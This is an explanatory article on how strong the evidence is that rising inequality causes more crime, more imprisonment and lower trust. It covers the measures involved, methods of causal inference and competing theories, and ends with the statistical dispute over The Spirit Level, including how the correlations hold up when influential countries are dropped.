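# How strong is the evidence that rising inequality causes social breakdown?

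## The claim, its measures and why cause is hard to show

Economic inequality is the uneven distribution of income or wealth among a society's members. Economists, criminologists and epidemiologists have asked for decades whether it harms whole societies as well as their poorest members. More unequal countries tend to have more homicide, more prisoners and less trust between strangers. Researchers disagree about whether inequality causes these differences or is only correlated with them.

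The strong form of the claim is that inequality causes more crime, more imprisonment and less trust. It applies to changes in inequality as well as its level, so a country whose income gaps widen should expect all three to get worse. In *The Spirit Level at 15*, an update of the 2009 book that made the argument famous, Pickett, Gauhar and colleagues (2024) write that "High inequality leads to high imprisonment rates", and that trust and homicide worsen when inequality does. To fit this evidence, social breakdown here means a marked and lasting rise in crime or imprisonment, or a lasting fall in trust. The term does not cover riots or political violence, which are different events and are named separately.

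Forecasts about artificial intelligence have revived the claim. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in a letter of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as reported by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Six months later, sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement, printed in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and does not mention crime.

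### Inequality, poverty and lost work

Amodei worries about wealth at the top, while the economists worry about jobs. Poverty differs from both, and any of the three can change without the others changing.

Inequality is a gap between people, whereas poverty is a shortfall against a line. The British government draws that line in two ways in *Households Below Average Income* (2026). A household is in relative low income if it has less than 60% of that year's median income. It is in absolute low income if it has less than 60% of the median in a fixed reference year, adjusted for inflation. If every real income doubled, absolute low income would fall sharply, but relative low income and the usual measures of inequality would not change. Tom Waters of the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) says that British incomes have grown slowly for rich and poor alike over the past 15 years, so inequality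 has held steady and absolute poverty has fallen only very slowly.

Displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks because a machine, a software system or an import replaces the worker. It may lead to unemployment, or the worker may find another job within a month. Even mass loss of work need not widen income gaps if the state replaces the lost wages. Bourquin, Brewer and Wernham (2022) report in *Trends in income and wealth inequalities* that household incomes at the bottom of the distribution rose in 2020–21, when much of the British economy was shut, although they have doubts about the quality of that year's survey data. Wealth gaps seem to have widened in the same period. The European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe (ESDE) 2024* credits government support for the broad stability of income inequality in the European Union through recent crises. Inequality can also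 rise without any displacement, for example if executives' pay doubles and nobody loses a job.

So evidence about the effects of layoffs, such as a finding that laid-off workers commit more crime, can't replace evidence about the effects of inequality, or vice versa.

### Three ways to measure inequality

The most common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person has all the income). Researchers often multiply it by 100 and report it in points. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it with the example of two people who meet by chance and compare incomes. The Gini coefficient is the average income gap across every possible pair in the population, divided by twice the mean income.

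Imagine a village of five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. There are ten pairs. The poorest villager's gaps with the others are 10, 20, 30 and 90, the next villager's remaining gaps are 10, 20 and 80, and the last three pairs give 10, 70 and 60. These add up to 400, so the average gap is 40. The mean income is also 40, and 40 divided by 80 gives a Gini of 0.5. (A variant of the formula that also pairs each person with himself gives 0.4 here. In a country of millions the two versions agree.)

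Eurostat's *Income quintile share ratio* (2021) defines the 80:20 ratio, a simpler measure, as the total income of the richest fifth divided by that of the poorest fifth. In the village it is 100 divided by 10, or 10. Real rich countries have much lower ratios. In Ireland in 2024, the richest fifth had 36.6% of income and the poorest fifth 9.7%, which the country's statistics office, the CSO, reports as a ratio of 3.8. A top income share is the fraction of all income that goes to the richest 1% or 10%. With only five villagers, the nearest equivalent is the richest villager's share, which is 50%.

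Now suppose a landlord takes over, leaving four villagers with 20 each and the landlord with 120. Total income is still 200 and the Gini is still 0.5, since four pairs have a gap of 100 and the other six have none. But the 80:20 ratio has fallen from 10 to 6, and the top share has risen from 50% to 60%. Inequality has therefore stayed the same, fallen or risen, depending on the measure.

The economist Francisco Ferreira gives the general rule in the World Bank's *In defense of the Gini Coefficient*. It uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. If one country's curve lies above another's all the way along, every measure that meets a few basic conditions will rank the first country as more equal. If the curves cross, as the village's do before and after the landlord, the ranking depends on which gaps a measure weighs most heavily.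 Top shares and the 80:20 ratio also have the weakness that neither changes when money passes from one middling household to a richer middling household.

The Gini can miss differences at the very top. Economics from the Top Down's *Problems with measuring inequality* (2019) constructs two societies with the same Gini, in one of which the top 1% take 7.5% of all income and in the other more than 31%. Britain's Gini has stayed between 0.332 and 0.357 since the early 1990s, despite larger changes at the top. Bourquin and colleagues show that the top 1% kept pulling away from everyone else until the financial crisis of the late 2000s. Their share of after-tax income then fell from 14% in 2009–10 to 11% in 2018–19, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Higher taxes have reduced after-tax top income inequality*. Capital as Power's *When Inequality Increases and Decreases at the Same Time* (2020)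 finds a handful of countries where the Gini has fallen since 1980 while the top 1% share has grown.

The Gini also depends on whether it is calculated from wages, income before or after tax, wealth or consumption, as IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* explains. Britain's official income Gini for the year to March 2025 is 33% before housing costs and 37% after them. The wealth gap between a Briton in the middle of the distribution and one near the top grew from £299,000 to £432,000 in the decade after 2006–08, but the usual relative measures of wealth inequality barely changed. Amodei's fear concerns wealth, so a study of crime and the income Gini is only indirect evidence about it.

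The choice of measure also affects the results. In the technical appendix to *The Spirit Level at 15*, Pickett correlates homicide with inequality across 22 rich countries and gets 0.49 with the Gini and 0.63 with the 80:20 ratio. She concludes that the choice between them makes little difference, which is fair for the direction of the relationship but not for its strength. Squaring the correlations shows that the Gini accounts for about 24% of the variation in homicide between countries, and the ratio for about 40%.

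### Measuring crime, imprisonment and trust

Countries count homicide better than any other crime. A killing usually leaves a body, and the police and the death registry both have reason to record it. The main problem is that homicide is rare, so a single attack can change the rate substantially. A country of five million people with a rate of 1 per 100,000 has 50 killings a year, so one attack with ten victims raises the rate by a fifth. Good trauma care also lowers the rate, because some victims who would have died survive and the attacks on them are counted as assaults.

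Police figures for theft are much less reliable, because they depend on whether victims report the theft and whether officers record it. Suppose one country has 1,000 thefts and victims report 60% of them, while another has 1,500 and victims report 30%. If the police record every report, they will count 600 thefts in the first country and 450 in the second, so the country with more theft will appear to have less. People report more when they have insurance to claim on and when they expect the police to help, and both may well vary with inequality. Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims avoid part of this problem, but few countries have run them for long in the same form.

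The imprisonment rate, the number of prisoners per 100,000 residents, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. It roughly equals the number of people per 100,000 who enter prison each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If 100 people per 100,000 enter each year and stay six months, the rate is 50. If judges double the sentences, the rate rises to 100 even if crime does not increase. Pickett and colleagues attribute the link between inequality and imprisonment mainly to harsher sentences, not to more crime. A rising imprisonment rate is therefore primarily evidence about punishment, and is evidence of disorder only if crime rises too.

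Social trust is the belief that most people can be trusted, and surveys usually measure it with one question. The standard wording, given in *In Equality, We Trust* (Gould and Hijzen, 2017), asks respondents whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful". In the United States, the share choosing the first answer fell from about 50% in the early 1970s to 33%. The question is useful because it is short and has a long history, but respondents decide for themselves who "most people" are. Someone in a small homogeneous town may think of neighbours, while someone in a large city may think of strangers on a train. Changes in the population also affect the results. Americans have become more educated, and educated people trust more, so Gould and Hijzen find a steeper decline once they adjust for education. Political trust, meaning trust in parliament, parties, courts and other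 public institutions, needs separate questions because a scandal can destroy it without reducing trust between neighbours.

### Why a correlation can mislead

Even perfect measures would not by themselves show that inequality causes social breakdown. Kenworthy (2016), in *Is income inequality harmful?*, gives the example of a vitamin supplement. People who take it may be healthier than people who don't even if it is useless, because they may differ in other ways that are good for health. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The United States is more unequal than Denmark, but it also has far more guns and a different history of race and settlement, and any of these might explain a difference in homicide. Cause matters for policy because, as Gould and Hijzen note, a higher minimum wage or a more progressive tax might restore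 trust if inequality itself lowers it. If something else drives both inequality and trust, such measures may not do much.

Reverse causation is the possibility that social breakdown increases inequality. Crime can drive employers and better-off families out of a district, leaving the remaining residents poorer. A prison record lowers a person's earnings for years, so a country that imprisons more people may widen its income gaps. Voters who distrust strangers may be less willing to pay for benefits that strangers receive.

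A subtler mistake is to infer individual behaviour from group averages, known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose two towns have the same average income of 20. In the even town everyone earns 20, while in the split town half the residents earn 10 and half earn 30. The yearly risk of committing a robbery depends only on a person's own income: 10 in 1,000 for those who earn 10, 4 in 1,000 for those who earn 20, and 2 in 1,000 for those who earn 30. The even town will have 4 robbers per 1,000 residents and the split town will have 6. The more unequal town has more robbery, even though envy and resentment play no part. Redistribution would still reduce robbery in the split town, so in one sense inequality is a cause. But it acts through low income, and a researcher who concluded from the town averages that seeing other people's wealth drives people to crime would be wrong.

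Drawing conclusions about countries from studies of individuals is risky too. Kenworthy observes that many studies of how individuals respond to financial incentives suggest lower taxes should speed up growth, but that rich countries with lower taxes have not grown faster. Effects on individuals may be too small to matter for a country, or something else may offset them.

### Following the same countries over time

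One remedy is to study what happens within each country when its inequality changes, instead of comparing different countries. A cross-sectional study compares places at one time, while a panel study follows the same places over several years. The two can produce very different results, as an invented example shows.

| Country | Gini before | Gini after | Homicides per 100,000 before | Homicides per 100,000 after |
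|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 28 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 35 | 38 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

At the start, B's Gini was 10 points higher than A's and its homicide rate was 4.0 per 100,000 higher, a difference of 0.4 per Gini point. If that relationship were causal, a 3-point rise in Gini should have added 1.2 homicides per 100,000 in each country. Instead, the homicide rate fell by a tenth in both. The comparison accurately described the difference between the countries, but using it to predict the effect of rising inequality gave the wrong direction of change.

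The standard tool for such data is a regression with fixed effects:

`y_it = a_i + t_t + b*Gini_it + c*X_it + e_it`

Here `y_it` is the outcome, such as the homicide rate, in country i and year t. `a_i` is a separate constant for each country, which accounts for everything about the country that does not change over the period, measured or not, such as its geography or colonial past. `t_t` is a separate constant for each year, which accounts for whatever affects all countries at once, such as a worldwide recession. `Gini_it` is inequality, and `b`, the main quantity of interest, is the change in the outcome associated with one extra Gini point. `X_it` stands for other measured factors that vary over time, such as unemployment or the share of young men, and `c` stands for their effects. `e_it` is the error, meaning the variation left over.

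Including the year term can reverse the sign of the estimate. With only `a_i` in the equation, the data for A and B give a `b` of −0.1, which would mean that rising inequality reduces homicide. With `t_t` added, A and B alone give no estimate, because their Ginis rose by the same 3 points and the effect of inequality cannot be separated from that of a trend common to both, such as an ageing population. A third country, C, makes an estimate possible if its Gini stays at 30 while homicide falls from 3.0 to 2.4. Homicide then fell by 0.6 where inequality was flat, and by an average of 0.3 where it rose by 3 points, so the estimate of `b` becomes +0.1. On these figures, rising inequality did push homicide up, by a quarter of what the comparison between A and B suggested, but a general decline hid the effect. A fall in crime during a period of rising inequality therefore does not by itself refute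 the claim that inequality raises crime.

This is why Kenworthy, who compares changes across eighteen rich democracies from 1979 to 2007, requires inequality to have risen by different amounts in different countries. He also has to assume that any harm would show up within those 28 years. If inequality does its damage in childhood and the effects take a generation to appear, his method can miss them.

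Fixed effects also don't rule out reverse causation or control for a confounder that changes along with inequality, such as a drug epidemic that arrives as factories close. And because the Gini often moves by only a point or two in a decade, survey error can make up much of the measured change, which tends to pull the estimate of `b` towards zero. A null result from a panel study is therefore stronger evidence against a large, quick effect than against a small or slow one.

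Researchers try to get round these problems with an instrumental variable, an outside event that shifts inequality for reasons unconnected with crime or trust. Suppose the world price of coffee jumps, and landowners in coffee districts grow richer while districts that grow maize see no change. The researcher uses only the part of the change in inequality that the coffee price explains, and checks whether crime moved with it. Local crime cannot have set the world price, so this rules out reverse causation. The price must move inequality, which anyone can check in the data. It must also affect crime only through inequality, which is doubtful in the coffee example because a higher price also creates picking jobs and gives thieves something more valuable to steal. No statistical test can fully settle this second condition, so the reader has to judge the argument for it case by case.

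## Why inequality might raise crime, imprisonment and distrust

Judging whether coffee prices could affect crime other than through inequality requires a theory of how inequality affects crime. Social scientists have several theories, which differ on which crimes would rise, who would commit them, and whether the rich getting richer has any effect if the poor are no worse off.

### Crime as a choice

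The economist Gary Becker treated crime as one possible use of a person's time. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that someone commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than the utility of doing something else:

`p*U(Y - f) + (1 - p)*U(Y) > U(W)`

Here `p` is the chance of conviction, `f` is the punishment converted into money, `Y` is the gain from the offence, `W` is what the same time would earn in legal work, and `U` converts money into satisfaction. Suppose a burglary brings in £500, the chance of conviction is one in ten, a conviction costs the burglar the equivalent of £2,000, and the same hours of legal work pay £350. To someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the burglary is worth £500 minus a tenth of £2,000, or £300, so he chooses the legal work. He would switch to burglary if it brought in more than £550 or legal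 work paid less than £300.

Büttner (2022) points out in *Local inequality and crime* that the economic theory of crime mainly concerns poverty, since inequality can rise at the top of the distribution without lowering anyone's pay. The theory applies to inequality only with the further assumption that richer households own more that is worth stealing. That assumption covers theft, burglary and robbery, but not a fight outside a pub. Becker does count "psychic" income as part of the gain from an offence, so violence can be a rational choice too, but nothing in his model implies that violence becomes more rewarding when the rich get richer.

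### Frustration and weak neighbourhoods

In *Social Structure and Anomie*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1938) argued that people turn to crime when their culture encourages everyone to get rich but many have no legal way to do it. This explanation is known as strain theory, and "anomie" is the state in which rules no longer restrain people. Most people still conform, he argued, but "innovators" pursue the goal by illegal means, as the gangster Al Capone did. "Ritualists" give up the goal but follow the rules. "Retreatists", such as vagrants and addicts, give up both, and rebels want to replace both.

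Merton argued that poverty, even in the midst of plenty, does not produce a lot of crime unless the poor share the wider society's ambition to succeed. He used this to explain why poverty was less closely correlated with crime in south-eastern Europe than in the United States, even though the European poor seemed to have even less chance of moving up. By this argument, inequality should do the most damage where people believe that anyone can succeed but few actually can, and it might do very little in a rigid caste society.

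Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than the people one compares oneself with. Büttner quotes four conditions for it from the sociologist W. G. Runciman: a person lacks something, knows of others who have it, wants it, and thinks it realistic to get it. One way to measure a person's income gap is to add up how far they fall short of everyone richer and divide by the population. In the village with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the poorest villager scores 30 and the average score is 16. For any distribution, the average score equals the mean income multiplied by the Gini, in the version that also pairs each person with himself (here, 40 times 0.4). The Gini is therefore a good measure of relative deprivation if people compare themselves with everybody.

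Blau and Blau's *Cost of Inequality* (1982) used data on the 125 largest American metropolitan areas to examine whether urban violence results largely from inequality between races. In South Africa, Büttner found suggestive evidence that income gaps within racial groups contribute more to violent crime, and gaps between them more to property crime. Perhaps people envy those who resemble them but steal from those who have the most. Relative deprivation can explain violence as well as theft, because people angered by it may attack whoever is nearby.

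Clifford Shaw and Henry McKay, who studied delinquency in American cities in the 1940s, attributed it to neighbourhood conditions. According to *Social Disorganization and Theories of Crime and Delinquency* (1988), they argued that residents leave a deprived area as soon as they can afford to, newcomers of varied backgrounds replace them, and the area loses its social organisation. If neighbours don't know each other, nobody tells a boy's parents that he has been breaking windows. A later test across 238 British localities, *Community Structure and Crime*, measured social organisation by local friendships, control of teenagers on street corners and membership of organisations. The theory predicts more crime of every kind, and that a district will keep its high crime rate even as its residents change. The link to inequality is indirect, because a wide income gap without poverty gives people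 little reason to move out.

### Why trust might fall

If rich and poor people live in different districts and use different schools and hospitals, they seldom meet and have less reason to think their interests are shared. When surveys ask them whether "most people" can be trusted, they are then judging many strangers with whom they feel little in common. The cause of the income gap may matter as much as its size. Gould and Hijzen argue in Finance & Development (2017) that people lose faith in each other and in government when luck or unexplained factors widen the gap.

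*Trust and Growth* (Zak and Knack, 2001) gives a different reason, based on a formal model. A saver hands money to a randomly chosen broker, who alone knows what the investment earned and can pocket some of it. The saver can check up on the broker, but loses wages for every hour spent doing so, and stops when another hour of checking would recover only as much as an hour's work would pay. Trust in this model is the time that people do not spend checking. They check less if their wages are high, and more if they have more wealth to protect, if courts and regulators are weak, or if the broker is socially distant from them, since brokers in the model cheat strangers more than people like themselves.

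In this model, wider wage gaps reduce trust because Zak and Knack assume that low earners respond more than high earners to a change in their wage. Suppose two workers each earn £20 an hour and spend 10 hours a month checking. One worker's wage falls to £10 and he checks for 18 hours. The other's rises to £30 and she checks for 6. Total checking rises from 20 hours to 24, so trust falls. If high earners responded more strongly, the same change would increase trust. Zak and Knack's formal condition, that checking is "decreasing and concave" in the wage, describes this opposite case, so the result depends on the assumption they state in words. Gustavsson and Jordahl (2006), in *Inequality and Trust in Sweden*, add that even under that assumption the model shows an effect of low wages, not of inequality itself.

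Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, the epidemiologists who wrote *The Spirit Level*, offer a psychological explanation called status anxiety. They argue that larger income differences make rank more important, so people worry more about how others judge them. Some keep away from anyone outside their own circle. Others, especially young men with few other sources of respect, react violently to insults. Unlike Merton's theory, this one predicts harm among comfortable people too, because people in the middle also have others above them. *A New Old Macroeconomics of Social Cohesion* (Gangl et al., 2023) notes that the book has drawn sharp criticism for its methods and theory, but finds its basic claim consistent with a long series of cross-sectional studies of trust. Distance or unfairness could produce the same correlations without anxiety.

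### Why prisons might fill

Pickett and colleagues' emphasis on harsher sentences does not explain why unequal societies would punish more. *Punishment and Social Structure* (1939), by Georg Rusche and Otto Kirchheimer, offers an explanation based on the labour market. It argues that prison deters the poor only if it is worse than the life of the poorest free worker. When labour is scarce, that worker lives better and the state has a use for convicts' work. A surplus of labour makes free workers' lives worse, so prison has to get worse too. Later researchers predicted from this that imprisonment would rise with unemployment, even if crime did not. On this account, inequality that rose only because executives were paid more would not increase imprisonment.

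According to threat theories, better-off voters support more police and longer sentences when they see the poor, the jobless or an ethnic minority as dangerous, whether or not these groups are committing more crime. Inequality gives such voters more to lose and less contact with the people they fear. If these theories are right, rising inequality should increase punishment most where class and racial divisions coincide.

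*American imprisonment in comparative perspective* describes an influential account of how economic change and fear led to harsher punishment. In this account, manufacturing shrank from the 1970s, many people ended up in insecure work or none, recorded crime rose, and fearful voters who were themselves economically secure turned to "penal populism", or support for tougher sentences. But Denmark, Germany and Sweden kept fairly moderate penal systems while Britain and the United States became more severe, and American imprisonment rates are four to twelve times those of similarly developed economies. Economic change alone can't explain differences that large.

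The legal scholar Nicola Lacey, the political economist David Soskice and their colleagues offer an institutional explanation, contrasting coordinated market economies, such as the Nordic countries, with liberal ones, such as Britain and the United States. In a coordinated economy, employers invest in workers' long-term skills and parties negotiate policy in coalitions, so there is more reason to reintegrate offenders and less to gain from promising harsh punishment. In a liberal economy, employers hire and fire more freely and two parties compete for voters who worry about crime. The same institutions may produce both wide income gaps and full prisons. If so, wider gaps need not mean more prisoners when the institutions stay the same. They concede that researchers know the correlations much better than the mechanisms, and know more about how punishment increases inequality than about how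 inequality increases punishment.

### What could cancel the effect

The rich can spend money on protection. By Becker's figures, Americans spent about $2 billion on alarms, guards, lawyers and other private protection in 1965, while governments spent just over $4 billion on police, courts and corrections. In a 2018/19 South African survey that Büttner cites, 31% of people had taken physical measures such as fitting burglar doors, and 7% had invested in private security. Such protection may shift crime onto the poor. Levitt (1999) reports that in the mid-1970s American households with incomes below $25,000 (in 1994 dollars) suffered slightly fewer burglaries than those above $50,000, but that by 1994 the poorer households were 60% more likely to be burgled. One possible explanation is that the rich bought alarms and burglars turned to poorer homes, but there could be others.

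Economic growth may offset inequality's effect on crime if it raises wages at the bottom, since better legal pay makes crime less attractive. But growth also means there is more to steal. Merton quotes the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's observation that crime did not fall as economic conditions improved in the late nineteenth century. The effect of growth on trust is also unclear. In Zak and Knack's model, people check on others less when wages are higher but more when they have greater wealth. They also mention the economist Mancur Olson's argument that rapid growth can break up traditional social ties.

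People also misjudge how unequal their society is. Merton thought that a person's own evaluation of his chances strongly affects how he responds, and envy and status anxiety must also depend on what people perceive. If the top 1% pull away and nobody notices, none of these three mechanisms should have any effect. But a burglar can still be tempted by a house he sees, whatever he believes about the national income distribution.

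### Two towns

Imagine two towns, Millbrook and Overton, with 1,000 households each. In both, 900 households have an income of £20,000. The other 100 have £40,000 in Millbrook and £200,000 in Overton. The Gini coefficient is 0.08 in Millbrook and 0.43 in Overton, although the poorest 90% have the same income in both. Now suppose that job losses cut the income of half of Millbrook's 900 poorer households to £8,000.

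| Theory | Overton, with its richer top | Millbrook, after the job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Becker | More theft, burglary and robbery, unless the rich protect themselves | More theft, burglary and robbery |
| Merton | More crime only if the poor share the ambition and can't achieve it legally | More crime and more retreat into drink or drugs, as the legal route closes |
| Relative deprivation | More theft and violence if the poor compare themselves with the rich | More theft and violence, especially where neighbours kept their jobs |
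| Status anxiety | More violence and less trust at all income levels | More violence and less trust, mostly among those who lost status |
| Shaw and McKay | No change, unless rising rents push the poor out | More crime of every kind, after a delay, as families leave |
| Zak and Knack | Probably less trust | Less trust among those with savings to protect |
| Rusche and Kirchheimer | No change | Harsher punishment, even if crime stays flat |
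| Threat theories | Harsher punishment if the rich fear the poor | Harsher punishment if voters fear the jobless |
| Lacey and colleagues | No change under the same institutions | Depends on the country's institutions |

Becker's predictions follow from the earlier arithmetic. If the typical loot in Overton is £700, a burglary there is worth £500 after allowing for the risk, more than the £350 from work. If the rich fit alarms that double the chance of conviction to one in five, its value falls to £300 and the burglar goes back to work. In Millbrook, the typical loot is still £500 after the layoffs, which makes a burglary worth £300 after the same allowance for risk. Casual work there now brings in only £100 for the same hours, so burglary is the better choice.

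Zak and Knack's result about wage gaps does not apply to Overton, because it compares societies with the same average wage and Overton's average is higher. Greater social distance and greater wealth would both tend to increase checking there, while the high wages of the rich would tend to reduce it.

The job losses raise Millbrook's Gini only to 0.29, still far below Overton's. Yet Becker, Shaw and McKay, and Rusche and Kirchheimer all predict trouble more firmly for Millbrook than for Overton. A researcher who knew only the two Ginis would expect more trouble in Overton.

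### Telling the theories apart

Unlike these towns, real places with wide income gaps often have a lot of poverty too. Ousey (2000), in *Explaining Regional and Urban Variation in Crime*, reviews decades of American research and concludes, from somewhat mixed evidence, that crime rises with both absolute and relative deprivation. The cleanest test would follow places where top incomes rise while incomes and employment at the bottom stay the same. If crime still rises there, poverty can't be the whole explanation.

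Researchers can also compare types of crime. *Inequality And Crime* (Kelly, 2000) found that in American urban counties, inequality had no effect on property crime but a strong effect on violent crime. Inequality that was 10% higher went with at least 5% more violence. Poverty and police activity affected property crime but had little effect on violence. This favours strain and social disorganisation as explanations of violence, and Becker's theory as an explanation of theft by the poor. Rich targets may still tempt thieves, because better protection could cancel out the effect on property crime. Büttner's data on 1,085 South African police precincts suggest that this happens. Violent crime rose steadily with inequality, but property crime rose and then fell in the most unequal precincts.

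The two explanations also predict crime in different places. Thieves attracted by valuable goods should travel to rich areas, while frustrated people should mostly be violent close to home. Büttner found more vehicle theft and aggravated robbery in precincts richer than their neighbours, as the first explanation predicts.

Gustavsson and Jordahl propose comparing trust among people who earn the same wage but live in more and less equal places. If inequality affects trust only through Zak and Knack's wage effect, these people should be equally trusting. If people dislike inequality itself, those in less equal places should still be less trusting, especially if they object strongly to income gaps. Gustavsson and Jordahl found this pattern in Sweden. Researchers could test the theories of punishment against each other in a similar way, by holding crime constant and checking whether imprisonment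 follows unemployment, top incomes or changes in political institutions.

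## Comparisons between countries at one point in time

The most famous evidence that inequality damages societies can't distinguish between these theories, because it compares rich countries while controlling for very little else.

### How Wilkinson and Pickett built their case

For *The Spirit Level* (2009), Wilkinson and Pickett began with the 50 richest countries on a World Bank list. They dropped countries with fewer than 3 million people, to exclude tax havens, and countries for which they found no United Nations figures on income inequality. Of the 23 that remained, Japan and the Nordic countries were the most equal, and Portugal, the United States and Singapore were the least equal. They measured inequality by the 80:20 ratio, averaged it over four years of UN reports to reduce chance variation, and compared it with outcomes from about 1999 to 2004.

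The index combines ten problems chosen for their "social gradient", meaning that they are more common among poorer people within a country. Seven have little to do with social breakdown: life expectancy, infant mortality, obesity, mental illness, school results, teenage births and social mobility. The other three are trust, homicide and imprisonment. A country's score is the mean of its distances from the average country on all ten, measured in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread). A country one standard deviation worse than average on homicide and average on everything else would score 0.1.

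The book's main evidence was a series of scatter plots with straight lines fitted through them, which didn't account for any third factor. *Does income inequality cause health and social problems?* (Rowlingson, 2011) lists the correlations. Ignoring the signs, they range from 0.42 for infant mortality to 0.93 for social mobility and average about 0.59. The index that combines the measures has a higher correlation with inequality, 0.87, partly because averaging cancels out some of the peculiarities of each measure. If ten measures each have a correlation of 0.6 with inequality and 0.4 with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.88 with inequality. The 0.87 is therefore a poor guide to how closely homicide or trust follows inequality.

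### The 2024 update

Pickett and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same countries except Singapore, because the new inequality data came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries to which Singapore does not belong. They compared inequality in 2013 with outcomes mainly from 2019 to 2022, to allow time for any effect to appear. The table shows each correlation, followed in brackets by its square, which is the share of the variation between countries that inequality accounts for.

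| Outcome | 2009 book, 80:20 ratio | 2024 update, Gini | 2024 update, 80:20 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.66 (44%) | −0.57 (32%) | −0.62 (38%) |
| Homicide | 0.47 (22%) | 0.49 (24%) | 0.63 (40%) |
| Imprisonment | 0.67 (45%) | 0.65 (42%) | 0.77 (59%) |

The relationships have lasted, so they were not a fluke of one year's data. But testing them again in the same countries is weaker evidence than testing them in new ones. The United States and Israel are still very unequal and the Scandinavian countries are still among the most equal, so other differences between these countries could have produced the same pattern both times.

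Life expectancy is the exception. Its correlation with the Gini is now −0.19, which accounts for 4% of the variation and is too weak to distinguish from chance. Pickett and colleagues suggest that the effects of inequality take time to appear and that small countries distort the result. When countries are weighted by population, the correlation is −0.72. Rowlingson had already argued that an analysis with countries as its units should not weight them by population, and the original book did not weight them.

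These percentages describe how closely the countries lie to a straight line. The 24% for homicide would be the same if homicide caused inequality, and it does not mean that inequality causes 24% of killings or that killings would fall by 24% if incomes were equal. With only 22 countries, the usual 95% range around the correlation of 0.49 is also wide, running from about 0.09, which is almost no relationship, to 0.76, which is a very strong one.

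### The critics and their politics

Two detailed attacks on *The Spirit Level* appeared in 2010. Saunders, an emeritus professor of sociology at the University of Sussex, re-examined the book's statistics in *Beware False Prophets*, written for Policy Exchange, a think tank he describes as centre-right. The other was Christopher Snowdon's *The Spirit Level Delusion: Fact-Checking the Left's New Theory of Everything*. A post on his blog of the same name, *20 questions for Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett* (2010), prints their answers alongside his rejoinders. The TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, also criticised the book in *The Spirit Level Debate*.

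The other side has politics too. Wilkinson and Pickett co-founded the Equality Trust, which campaigns for smaller income gaps and asked parliamentary candidates to sign an "Equality Pledge" in 2010. The Trust published the 2024 update, and a Labour MP wrote the foreword. Rowlingson's review is useful because she belonged to neither camp. She wrote it for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a social-policy charity. (A separate body with a similar name, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, gave the Equality Trust money to start up.)

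### Which countries belong in the comparison

Portugal was the poorest country in the 2009 sample, with an average income of $22,080 in 2008, adjusted for local prices. Snowdon points out that the book omits the Czech Republic ($22,790), Slovenia ($26,910), South Korea ($28,120) and Hong Kong ($43,960), though all were richer than Portugal in the same World Bank series. In *When Prophecy Fails*, Saunders (2011) says that Hong Kong and South Korea are fairly unequal but do well on most of the book's measures, so adding them would have weakened the book's case.

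Wilkinson and Pickett reply that they ranked countries by a different World Bank measure, the one the Bank itself uses to classify countries as rich or poor. To compare similar countries, they included only older, developed market economies. When they tested adding Slovenia, which they had left out because of its size, the homicide correlation moved from 0.43 to 0.42 and the imprisonment correlation from 0.65 to 0.66. Snowdon answers that an earlier paper of theirs had used a threshold of 2 million people, which allowed them to include Slovenia, and that including it helped their argument in that case.

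Rowlingson thinks a population threshold of 1 million would have been enough to exclude tax havens, but sees value in starting with similar countries. That seems fair, though it limits what the results can show. For example, Saunders assembled a larger sample of 44 countries by lowering the threshold and adding countries whose inequality figures he found in UN reports. Among 28 of these with prison data, after he removed four with extreme imprisonment rates, inequality accounted for only 6% of the variation in imprisonment. When he also removed five formerly communist countries, this rose to 41%. The link between inequality and imprisonment therefore holds in the West but not in eastern Europe, where imprisonment was high whatever the level of inequality.

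The source of the inequality data also matters. The UN figures made Japan one of the most equal countries. According to Saunders, those figures left out the self-employed, farmers and people living alone, who together make up nearly 40% of the Japanese population, and the OECD's fuller figures put Japan slightly on the unequal side of the middle. When Wilkinson and Pickett reran the original analysis with OECD data, inequality's correlation with trust stayed at −0.66 and its correlation with homicide fell only slightly, to 0.44, but its correlation with imprisonment fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

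### How much depends on the United States

One unusual country can create a correlation by itself. If four countries have Ginis of 25, 25, 30 and 30 and homicide rates of 1, 2, 1 and 2 per 100,000, the correlation between the two measures is zero. Adding a fifth country with a Gini of 40 and a homicide rate of 6 raises it to 0.89.

Saunders argues that the United States does this to the book's homicide graph. It had about 60 homicides per million people, while most of the other countries had between 10 and 20. (His charts label these figures as rates per 100,000, which would make them ten times too high.) The table shows what happened when he left out the United States and other countries that strongly affected the correlation. The p-value is the chance of finding a correlation at least this strong if the two things were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant if the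 p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Countries left out | Share of variation accounted for | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | None | 22% | 0.025 |
| Homicide | United States | 10% | 0.159 |
| Homicide | United States and Portugal | 2% | 0.533 |
| Trust | None | 44% | below 0.001 |
| Trust | Four Nordic countries | 17% | 0.046 |
| Imprisonment | None | 54% | below 0.001 |
| Imprisonment | United States and Singapore | 30% | 0.006 |
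| Imprisonment | United States, Singapore and four Nordic countries | 20% | 0.040 |

(Saunders adjusted the figures for trust and imprisonment slightly downwards to allow for the small sample, but not those for homicide.)

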